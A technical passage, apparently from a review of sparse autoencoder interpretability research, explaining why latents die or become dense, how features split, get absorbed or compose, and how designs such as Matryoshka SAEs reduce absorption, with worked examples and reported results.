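Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match badly reconstructed inputs. This resampling gives the latents a gradient again, because they should fire on those inputs and similar ones, which still have large reconstruction errors.

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which act throughout training, as an improvement on resampling. The SAE computes a second reconstruction from the dead latents alone, using an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential's slope is never zero, so even a latent with a negative input gets a gradient, which pushes it towards reconstructing what the live latents missed.

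A third remedy, initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, aims to prevent deaths early in training. Suppose that a latent fires with activation a while the remaining error is e. Adding the latent's contribution changes the squared error by

a² − 2a (dᵢ · e)

At the start of training, e is close to the input. If a latent's encoder and decoder share a direction, the latent fires on inputs that extend along its decoder direction, so dᵢ · e is positive and firing can reduce the error. If they are unrelated, dᵢ · e is close to zero on average. Firing then mostly adds error, and training lowers the latent's activation, possibly until it stops firing.

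The fourth remedy is the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, often called AuxK. During training, the SAE keeps track of latents that have not fired for a long time. After the normal reconstruction, it takes the dead latents with the largest readings and uses them to reconstruct the remaining error:

L_aux = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

Here ê is the reconstruction from the dead latents. Training adds this term to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

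In the earlier example with three latents, the input (3, 4) has the reconstruction (2, 3), leaving an error of (1, 1). A dead latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) could reduce the squared error from 2 to 0.04 by firing at 1.4. The auxiliary loss trains the latent towards doing this, so the latent may become useful enough to fire in the normal reconstruction.

### Early counts in very wide SAEs

In 2024, dead latents were a serious problem in the widest SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live in an SAE trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents died without remedies. With the mirrored initialisation and the auxiliary loss, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations from GPT-4.

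OpenAI's SAE therefore had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's, even though it was less than half as wide. But the two SAEs differed in many ways besides their remedies for dead latents, including the model they were trained on. Simon and colleagues also point out that Gao and colleagues subtracted the average activation from their inputs and did not report separately how much this helped. This step matters a great deal for some models.

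### Why most latents die in some models

With the same SAE settings, almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Simon and colleagues found that most of the latents were already dead before training began. They had expected unusual activations to disrupt training gradually.

They traced this to a few dimensions of the activation vector that are large on every input and hardly vary. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose random initial weight for this dimension is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, which outweighs everything else, so the latent always fires. With a weight of −0.01, it gets −10 and never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero for this dimension respond to differences between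 inputs.

The same happens whenever the average activation μ is large. At the start of training, when the constant vectors are zero, each reading is the sum of two parts:

rᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. Simon and colleagues compare their typical sizes with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For random initial weights, they derive the share of latents whose readings are never above zero:

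Φ(−C/γ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The constant C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs, because the largest of 100,000 normally distributed values is usually a little over four standard deviations above the average. A latent whose constant part is more than C standard deviations below zero has no realistic chance of firing.

For a TopK SAE with n latents, a similar argument gives the share that are never among the k largest:

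Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

This second formula is an approximation that becomes accurate when γ is above about 3. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the two formulas give these shares at the start of training:

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |

As γ grows further, the first share approaches 50%, since random weights are as likely to point against the average as along it. The second approaches 99.2%, because the same 64 latents have the largest readings on every input.

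γ is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well. The rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.82 for latents that are never above zero and 0.89 for latents that are never among the k largest. The first formula predicts slightly too many deaths on some layers, where activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution and an unusual input occasionally makes a seemingly dead latent fire.

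### Why the auxiliary loss is sometimes not enough

SAEs learn b_dec during training, so in principle they could learn to subtract the average activation and bring the dead latents back. Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, for which they could set γ. At γ = 20, some dead latents had positive readings that were never among the k largest. These revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the live latents' activations fell. Latents whose readings were always negative recovered far more slowly, and never did when the researchers froze b_dec.

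When the average is large, b_dec takes a long time to learn it. For γ up to 5, b_dec reached about 99% of the average within 200,000 steps. For γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead. When the inputs are large, a small change in a latent's weights has a large effect, whereas b_dec has to move the whole distance to the average. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the average first, leaving little error to move b_dec towards it.

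The auxiliary loss doesn't fix this, because it also applies ReLU to the readings of dead latents, so those with negative readings get no gradient. When it helps, it mainly prevents further deaths. As the activations of live latents shrink during training, some latents' readings fall below zero and those latents die. The auxiliary loss keeps many of the readings at risk above zero. This makes a large difference when γ is between 10 and 20, but a small one at 30 and above, where most of the dead latents had negative readings from the start. On the real models, the auxiliary loss reduced deaths in some cases but left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst ones.

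Simon and colleagues instead start b_dec at the centre of the activations. Their default centre is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. It works better than the mean for some models. Centring largely removes the constant part of each reading. It reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without any remedy, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring.

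Bricken and colleagues had already used centring in 2023, but later Anthropic releases left it out, and nobody had explained when it was necessary.

Centring also didn't work on every model. On Evo1, a genomic model, 73% of latents were dead at the start even with it, and about 58% were dead after training. In Evo1, 99% of the variance in activations lies along just 4 of 4,096 directions (the top principal components), so only latents aligned with those 4 are ever among the k largest. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, eliminated these deaths too. Latents can also die later in training if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high.

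The language models in these experiments were small by current standards, and most of the SAEs had 8,192 latents. The good results on language models therefore do not show that nearly all latents would now stay alive in an SAE with tens of millions of them, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Do overlapping directions kill latents?

Chaudhry and colleagues give a different geometric explanation, which they call feature starvation. When many decoder directions are similar, a tiny change in the input can completely change which sparse combination of them is best. A single-step encoder cannot track these abrupt changes, and some latents end up with readings that are always negative.

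They describe this sensitivity with a quantity that grows roughly as

‖D_inactiveᵀ D_active‖ / λ_min(D_activeᵀ D_active)

D_active and D_inactive contain the decoder directions of the active and inactive latents. The numerator measures how much the two groups overlap. The denominator, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, measures how distinct the active directions are from each other. It is 1 for two active directions at right angles and 0.1 for two with a cosine similarity of 0.9, which makes the sensitivity ten times as high for the same numerator.

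The second penalty in their own SAE design, on squared activations, is meant to keep this sensitivity bounded. The other penalty is heavier on latents with a low average activation, so it could kill latents that happen to be inactive early in training. The researchers therefore start by penalizing all latents equally and introduce the differences gradually.

To test the explanation, Chaudhry and colleagues generated artificial activations from 1,024 known directions in a space of 256 dimensions, with 16 directions active at a time. When the directions were independent, all designs worked reasonably well, though TopK SAEs had some dead latents and the new design had none. They then made the directions very similar by adding a large shared component to each. At typical levels of sparsity, over 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died, compared with about 41% in the new design.

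None of the SAEs used resampling, ghost gradients or an auxiliary loss, so the 95% applies to TopK without its usual protection. The shared component may also have killed latents in the way Simon and colleagues describe. If all 16 active directions have a strength of 1, their shared parts add up to a constant vector of length 15, while the parts that vary have a combined length of only about 1.3. γ is then about 12, and the TopK formula predicts that 96% of latents are dead at the start. The strengths in the experiment may have differed, but a large average activation could account for much of the result without any instability in the best combination. Repeating the test with centred activations would help separate the two explanations.

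### Sparser SAEs lose more latents

A study of medical search engines found many dead latents even with centring and mirrored initialisation. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, single vectors that represent a whole question or document. They also trained the SAEs to give similar latent activations to a question and the documents that answer it. On embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, their SAEs with 9,216 latents had the following average numbers of dead latents:

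| k | Dead without the auxiliary loss | Dead with the auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |
| 256 | 374 (4%) | not tested |

Without the auxiliary loss, the number of dead latents fell steeply as k rose, probably because a larger k lets more latents fire on each input and receive a gradient. With the auxiliary loss, the numbers varied a lot between the three training runs for each setting (the confidence interval for the 38 is ±116), so the increase from k = 64 to k = 128 may be due to chance.

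Matryoshka SAEs also have dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained several SAE designs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from known features. The Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best overall, but their scores dropped at low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this drop to dead latents rather than to a basic flaw in the design. They added a separate auxiliary loss for each nested group of latents, which reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

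### Are the rescued latents useful?

Keeping more latents alive helped in the protein model ESM3. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from a protein database and counted how many of them at least one latent could detect reliably.

| Width | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. On artificial data, the average similarity between each true direction and the closest latent rose from 0.38 to 0.97.

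Bouchacourt and Brison found no such benefit for medical search. Search quality on the collection they had trained on was about the same with and without the auxiliary loss. In ten comparisons on five other collections, seven showed no clear difference. In the other three, search quality was worse with the auxiliary loss, including a fall from 39.6 to 33.1 (out of 100) on one set of medical questions.

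The two results are compatible. The protein test rewards having a separate latent for each concept, but a search engine may not need this because it compares whole patterns of latent activations. The remedies also differ. Centring lets latents learn from the main loss from the start, while the auxiliary loss trains them on the error other latents leave, some of which may be specific to the training data.

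Counts of dead latents are hard to compare across studies because each study defines "dead" differently. Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire on any of 100,000 new inputs, while Bouchacourt and Brison check all the training documents and questions. A latent for a very rare concept could count as dead in a short test and alive in a longer one. In Simon and colleagues' SAEs, however, the counts barely changed beyond 100,000 inputs.

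### Latents that fire too often

Some latents, called dense latents, have the opposite fault and fire on a large share of inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 80 of them in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with a width of 131,000, but even so few can add much to what a researcher has to interpret. Eighty latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens would account for at least 8 of the active latents on an average token, which is at least a fifth of the total in an SAE with an L0 of 40.

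The L1 penalty on a Gated SAE's gates is large for latents that are strongly active on most inputs, which may explain why Gated SAEs have fewer of them. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs don't penalize a strongly active latent any more than a weakly active one.

Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are artefacts of training. The work on dead latents shows one way dense latents can arise without representing anything interesting. When the average activation is large, a latent that points along it fires on every input from the start.

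Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They found that dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions. A single latent's activation cannot go below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. One or the other can be active on nearly every input.

Sun and colleagues then removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. Fewer dense latents appeared. If the training method produced them regardless of the data, they should have come back, so they seem to come from the activations themselves.

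This test can't show that a dense latent represents a concept, because a large average activation is also a property of the activations. The roles that Sun and colleagues identified for many of the latents are better evidence. Some track position in the text, some mark parts of speech, and others affect how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are or favour words that begin with a particular letter. A language model plausibly needs this information on most tokens, so we should expect the latents for it to be dense. But another group of latents reconstructs a principal component of the activations, and it is less clear that these represent a concept.

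## Why do features split and get absorbed?

Even an SAE with accurate activation strengths and no dead latents can divide concepts among its latents in misleading ways. The main cause is the pressure for sparsity. When two features occur on the same input, using one latent for both is sparser than using one for each, so training favours the single latent as long as the reconstruction stays good.

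### Splitting, absorption and composition

This pressure can lead to three different patterns:

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Narrower latents replace a general one | "Starts with L" becomes one latent for capital L and one for small l |
| Absorption | The general latent survives, but with gaps where a narrower latent has taken over its direction | "Starts with S" doesn't fire on "short" |
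| Composition | Independent features merge into one latent | "Red" and "triangle" become "red triangle" |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting and absorption by treating each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In splitting, the narrow latents' sets barely overlap and together make up the general latent's set. In absorption, the general latent doesn't fire on some inputs that contain both the specific concept and the general one.

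By this definition, splitting loses no information about when the general concept is present, and the extra detail may be useful. But in practice, researchers can't recover the concept if the pieces are too numerous or too scattered to find. If "starts with L" had split into a latent for every word beginning with L, no single latent would represent the letter, and a researcher who looked at the latent for "lemon" would probably think it represented lemons and miss its connection to the first letter.

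### A worked example of absorption

Suppose a parent feature, such as "starts with S", occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with a child feature, such as "is the word 'short'", on another 10%. The child never occurs without the parent. The parent's direction p and the child's direction c are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when it is present.

An SAE with one latent per feature can reconstruct every token perfectly. So can an SAE that folds the parent into the child's latent, which then has the direction (p + c)/√2:

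| | Separate latents | Parent folded into the child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (30% of tokens) | parent's latent at 1 | parent's latent at 1 |
| Parent and child (10%) | parent's latent at 1, child's at 1 | child's latent at 1.41 |
| Neither (60%) | none | none |
| Mean L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| L1 cost on a token with the child | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

The parent's latent does not activate on tokens where the child feature occurs if its encoder weights are p − c. Its activation is then 1 when the parent feature occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both features occur.

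After folding, the parent's latent fires only on tokens with the parent, but it misses a quarter of them. A researcher who interprets the latent by reading texts on which it fires will see only correct examples, which don't reveal the tokens it misses.

Splitting can be seen as the extreme case in which the parent feature never occurs without one of its children. Once the parent is folded into the children's latents, its own latent would have nothing left to represent. For example, every L is either uppercase or lowercase, so a latent for each can together cover every case of "starts with L".

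### The proof and its assumptions

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which absorption can also be partial. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent goes into the child's latent:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | p − δc | p |
| Child's | c | c + δp |

On a token with both features, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1. The reconstruction is

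(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is correct for any δ. The L1 cost of the token is 2 − δ. If both features occur on a share q of tokens and the parent occurs alone on a share r, the average cost is q(2 − δ) + r. More absorption always lowers this cost, so full absorption is the cheapest option.

The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than one, which most SAEs forbid. If its length is fixed at one, the child's latent must activate at √(1 + δ²), and the token's sparsity penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This penalty still falls as δ rises, so the conclusion holds, but it falls from 2 to only about 1.41, rather than to 1 as in the proof.

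Chanin and colleagues also assume that all features are at right angles to each other, that each has a strength of exactly 1, and that the SAE represents all other features perfectly. They compare only SAEs whose weights have the form shown in the table. The proof shows that absorption has a lower loss than separate latents among these SAEs, but it doesn't show that training will produce absorption.

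Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in small experiments where they trained L1 SAEs with four latents on activations generated from four features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. The SAE learned the absorption pattern when one feature could occur only together with another, but it still represented the other two features correctly.

Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied a little from token to token. The folded latent contains parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't match both strengths on every token, and the parent's latent makes up the difference. On a token where both features had strength 1, the parent's latent fired at only 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent didn't fire at all. Absorption was weaker in another experiment, where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. There, the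 parent's latent fired at 0.67 on tokens that had both features.

### Why removing the L1 penalty doesn't help

Folding the parent into the child's latent also lowers L0, the number of active latents, so an L0 penalty like the one in JumpReLU SAEs creates the same incentive. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active, and absorption allows another latent to be active instead of the parent's.

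Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE that could use an average of two latents per input. They generated activations from 12 features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. An average input contained 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE could represent with one latent each. Absorption lets one latent represent the parent and child together, which reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9. The SAE learned a clear absorption pattern.

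The incentive exists wherever one concept implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples that pigs are mammals, India is in Asia, and red is a colour.

If the pressure for sparsity is strong enough, an SAE may lose the specific concepts instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study this case and, confusingly, also call it absorption. In their example, the latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single direction for fruit. Suppose that k such children are active on an input, and that leaving out what is specific to each adds α² to the squared error. With a penalty of λ per active latent, separate latents cost kλ and a single shared latent costs λ + kα². The shared latent is cheaper when

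λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three children and α = 0.5, that means a penalty above 0.375. This formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried on artificial data.

### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed concepts they could label correctly on every token, so they chose first letters. Their prompts list a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and end with a new word, such as "dog", for which the model should answer D.

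They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. A token's spelling shows whether it starts with S, but the probe is needed to show whether a simple classifier can read that from the activations. If the probe detects the letter but the SAE's latent for it doesn't fire, the latent missed information that was available in the activations.

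Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its own models. Chanin and colleagues used its JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with widths of 16k and 65k. They also trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

For most letters, one or two latents clearly matched the probe's direction, but they didn't classify tokens as well as the probes in any SAE. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many tokens. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer tokens but fired on many wrong ones.

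The latent for "short" is in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually does on S words, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction. Setting this latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the "starts with S" part of the latent to spell the word.

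To count such cases automatically, they used the following procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter by training probes on one latent, then two, and so on. An extra latent counts as a main latent if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splitting, such as capital and small L.
2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire.
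3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the right letter over the other letters.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the L1 and TopK SAEs. The rates varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. They plotted the rates but did not state an overall average.

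The true absorption rates are probably higher than the measured ones. The procedure misses absorption if two latents share it equally, or if the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers, so changing the latents at the original word no longer affects the answer, whether or not they have absorbed the letter.

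### Why changing the width or sparsity was not enough

Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This makes sense because "short" can absorb "starts with S" only if the SAE has a latent for "short", and a wider SAE has room for more latents for single words. Karvonen and colleagues later found that absorption got worse with width in all seven designs they tested, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

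A narrower SAE with a higher L0 should therefore have less absorption, but narrow SAEs leave out many concepts, and at a high L0 the letter latents fire on too many wrong tokens. No single L0 suited every letter, since many did best at about 30 to 50 and rare ones such as Z did best at the lowest. Chanin and colleagues concluded that tuning could reduce absorption but not remove it, because training still rewards SAEs of every size and sparsity for using fewer latents.

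### Measuring partial absorption in SAEBench

When Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench, they found that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were partial or involved several latents. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no count with a score for each token:

absorption score = A / (A + M)

M is how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction, and A is how much the other latents contribute. In the small experiment with varying strengths, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 on a token where it should have fired at 1. The folded latent supplied the other 0.78, so the score would be 0.78. The original procedure would have counted no absorption on this token, because the parent's latent fired.

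A token's score is zero if the main latents already account for all of the activation along the probe's direction. The final result is one minus the average score over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so a higher number means less absorption. The new test can be used at any layer because it doesn't require changing the model's activations. But it no longer checks whether the model uses the absorbing latents to spell the word.

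The method has filters to exclude latents that have little to do with the letter, but the published settings make these filters ineffective. The minimum similarity to the probe is −1, which every latent meets, the minimum contribution is 0, and the number of absorbing latents is unlimited. Any active latent that overlaps even slightly with the probe's direction therefore adds to A, while latents with negative overlap subtract nothing.

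For example, suppose an activation extends 10 units along the probe's direction. The main latent supplies 8, thirty unrelated latents supply 0.1 each, and ten others supply −0.1 each. The score is 3/(3 + 8), or about 27%, although no latent has absorbed the letter feature. There should be more of these chance overlaps at a high L0, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption there, so chance overlaps cannot explain the link between absorption and sparsity.

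Both versions of the test cover only spelling. Every word implies its first letter, and SAEs often have latents for single words, so first letters may be unusually easy to absorb. We can't infer from the results how often an SAE would absorb a more abstract concept such as deception. The SAEBench test also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however rarely it appears in real text. The results on the much smaller Pythia-160M followed a different pattern.

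*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, excluded the absorption test because it diagnoses one failure rather than scoring overall quality.

### What do larger SAEs add?

If splitting only added detail, a large enough SAE might eventually find a complete list of the model's basic features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller SAEs are complete and whether the latents of larger ones are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down further.

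"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares SAEs of different widths by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method it calls stitching. It uses eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. If an inserted latent reduces the reconstruction error, it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE counts it twice.

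Whether a latent helped depended largely on how similar its direction was to the closest one in the smaller SAE. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly reduced the error, so Leask and colleagues classified them as novel. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure" and has no close match in the smallest SAE. On inputs where it fires, squared error was higher than on other inputs by 0.59 for the smallest SAE and by 0.29 for the larger one. The smallest SAE was therefore missing some concepts altogether.

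The larger SAE's remaining latents resembled ones in the smaller SAE, and replacing the smaller SAE's latents with them lowered the error and, on average, the L0. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, as in ordinary splitting. Others resembled several of its latents at once, which suggests composition.

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents to represent a red triangle. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Unlike in absorption, neither feature implies the other, but the gain in sparsity is the same. Composition requires more latents because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of separate features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, an SAE would need 10,000 latents for the combinations,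 instead of 200 for the separate features.

It can be hard to tell which features are basic, even in artificial data. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) set out to show that very small SAEs learn composed features. A reader objected that the true features in their first dataset weren't the ones they had intended. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features from that dataset.

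To see whether latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby had parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

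To check that these breakdowns made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing them with the closest latents from that SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

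However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein that isn't a combination of more general concepts. The breakdown also doesn't show whether composition or absorption produced a latent. "Einstein" starts with E, so an "Einstein" latent that had absorbed the "starts with E" feature would also contain it as a part. To distinguish the two, one would have to check whether the "starts with E" latent fails to fire on "Einstein".

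Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any complete set of basic features exists. They recommend trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. Their experiments covered only two language models and no SAEs with millions of latents.

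## Which training changes reduced splitting and absorption?

The Matryoshka SAE reduced splitting and absorption far more than the other designs in SAEBench. But it reconstructs activations slightly less well and is more prone to hedging, the mixing of correlated features into one latent. Several later methods reportedly reduce absorption further, but most of the evidence comes from their inventors.

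Karvonen and colleagues found that every newer design in SAEBench had less absorption than the original ReLU SAE. One possible reason is that any partial absorption lowers an L1 penalty, whereas absorption helps meet a limit on the number of active latents only when it turns the parent's latent off completely. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gated SAE still has an L1 penalty on its gates.

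Reconstruction quality did not predict absorption well. When reconstructions replaced the model's activations at L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best and the Matryoshka SAE came fifth out of seven. Yet the Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption. P-annealing had less absorption than the Gated SAE but worse reconstructions. Absorption grew least with width in the Matryoshka SAE. Its overall advantage in SAEBench was clearest at L0 between 40 and 200, and above 200 it often had none.

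### Why tying the encoder to the decoder was not enough

Before the Matryoshka SAE, there seemed to be a simpler remedy in the tied SAE, which uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. Absorption requires an encoder that differs from the decoder. In the earlier example, the parent's latent has the decoder direction p but the encoder weights p − c, and the −c keeps it from firing on tokens with the child. In a tied SAE, the parent's latent could include −c only by also subtracting the child's direction from the reconstruction whenever it fired.

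Tying the weights eliminated absorption in a toy model with four features and four latents. But when researchers from the group that named absorption trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, they still found faulty latents. In *Broken Latents*, they varied the number of latents in toy models to find out why.

Tied SAEs did very well when they had more latents than features. Given eight latents and four independent features, an ordinary SAE learned one feature twice and added a latent for a combination of two other features. The tied SAE learned one latent per feature, and its other four latents died. It also learned the right latents when some features implied others.

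Tying failed when the SAE had fewer latents than features and some features occurred together. The researchers trained a tied SAE with five latents on 20 features. When the features were independent, each latent matched one of them. They then made feature 12, which had no latent, appear whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The latents for 5 and 7 both took on part of feature 12, because this reduced the reconstruction error. The latent for 5 also took on a negative part of feature 7, and vice versa, probably because this avoided counting feature 12 twice when both fired. This shortage of latents is the more realistic case, because a language model almost certainly has more features than any SAE has latents.

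The researchers tried to repair these latents with a second loss. The faulty latents fired strongly on their main feature and weakly on the feature mixed in with it, so the new loss penalized a latent for overlapping with any input on which it fired at less than 70% of its recent maximum. This worked in the toy models, though in one of them the SAE stopped representing the parent feature altogether. The researchers struggled to make it work on real language models, where they suspect that strong and weak activations overlap too much for a threshold to separate them.

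### How the Matryoshka loss discourages absorption

The Matryoshka SAE leaves the encoder alone and changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents (a prefix), and L_aux is an auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents. The sum runs over a few chosen prefix sizes, ending with the full width. The main experiment used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK first selects the active latents from the whole SAE, and each prefix then uses the selected latents that fall within it. A latent among the first 2,048 therefore contributes to all five reconstructions, while one after the first 30,720 contributes only to the full one.

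To see why this discourages absorption, take a token with both the parent and the child feature, so that x = p + c. Suppose the smallest prefix contains the parent's latent but not the child's:

| | Parent's latent fires | Child's latent has absorbed the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the small prefix | p | 0 |
| Squared error of the small prefix | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error of the full SAE | 0 | 0 |
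| Total error | 1 | 2 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the error of its full reconstruction, so absorption uses one fewer active latent without increasing the error. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the error. With a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, absorption would lower the total loss for any λ above zero in the ordinary SAE, but only for λ above 1 in the Matryoshka SAE.

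The loss discourages splitting for a similar reason. A prefix of 2,048 latents is too small to give every word that begins with L its own latent, so a single latent for the letter reduces the prefix's error more. The protection depends on parent and child being in different groups. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, no prefix contains the parent without the child, so the loss no longer penalizes absorption.

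Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka loss on artificial activations from a tree of features, in which a child feature could appear only with its parent. Parent latents turned off when their children fired in the ordinary SAE but stayed active in the Matryoshka SAE, whose decoder directions also matched the true features with little overlap.

Another test used a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", and each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for each name, but its general latent for female words still fired on both.

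### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with the existing SAEBench ones, keeping the order of the training data and the training settings the same. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
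| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

The measure of splitting is the average number of main latents per letter in the first-letter test. The loss of two percentage points in variance explained is small, and at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions.

Further experiments suggest that the nested loss causes the reduction in absorption, because weakening it brings some of the absorption back. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller prefixes less weight, the model's predictions from the reconstructions improved to the level of BatchTopK, but absorption increased. Using three prefixes instead of five had the same two effects. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but made the reconstructions and the interpretability of the latents clearly worse.

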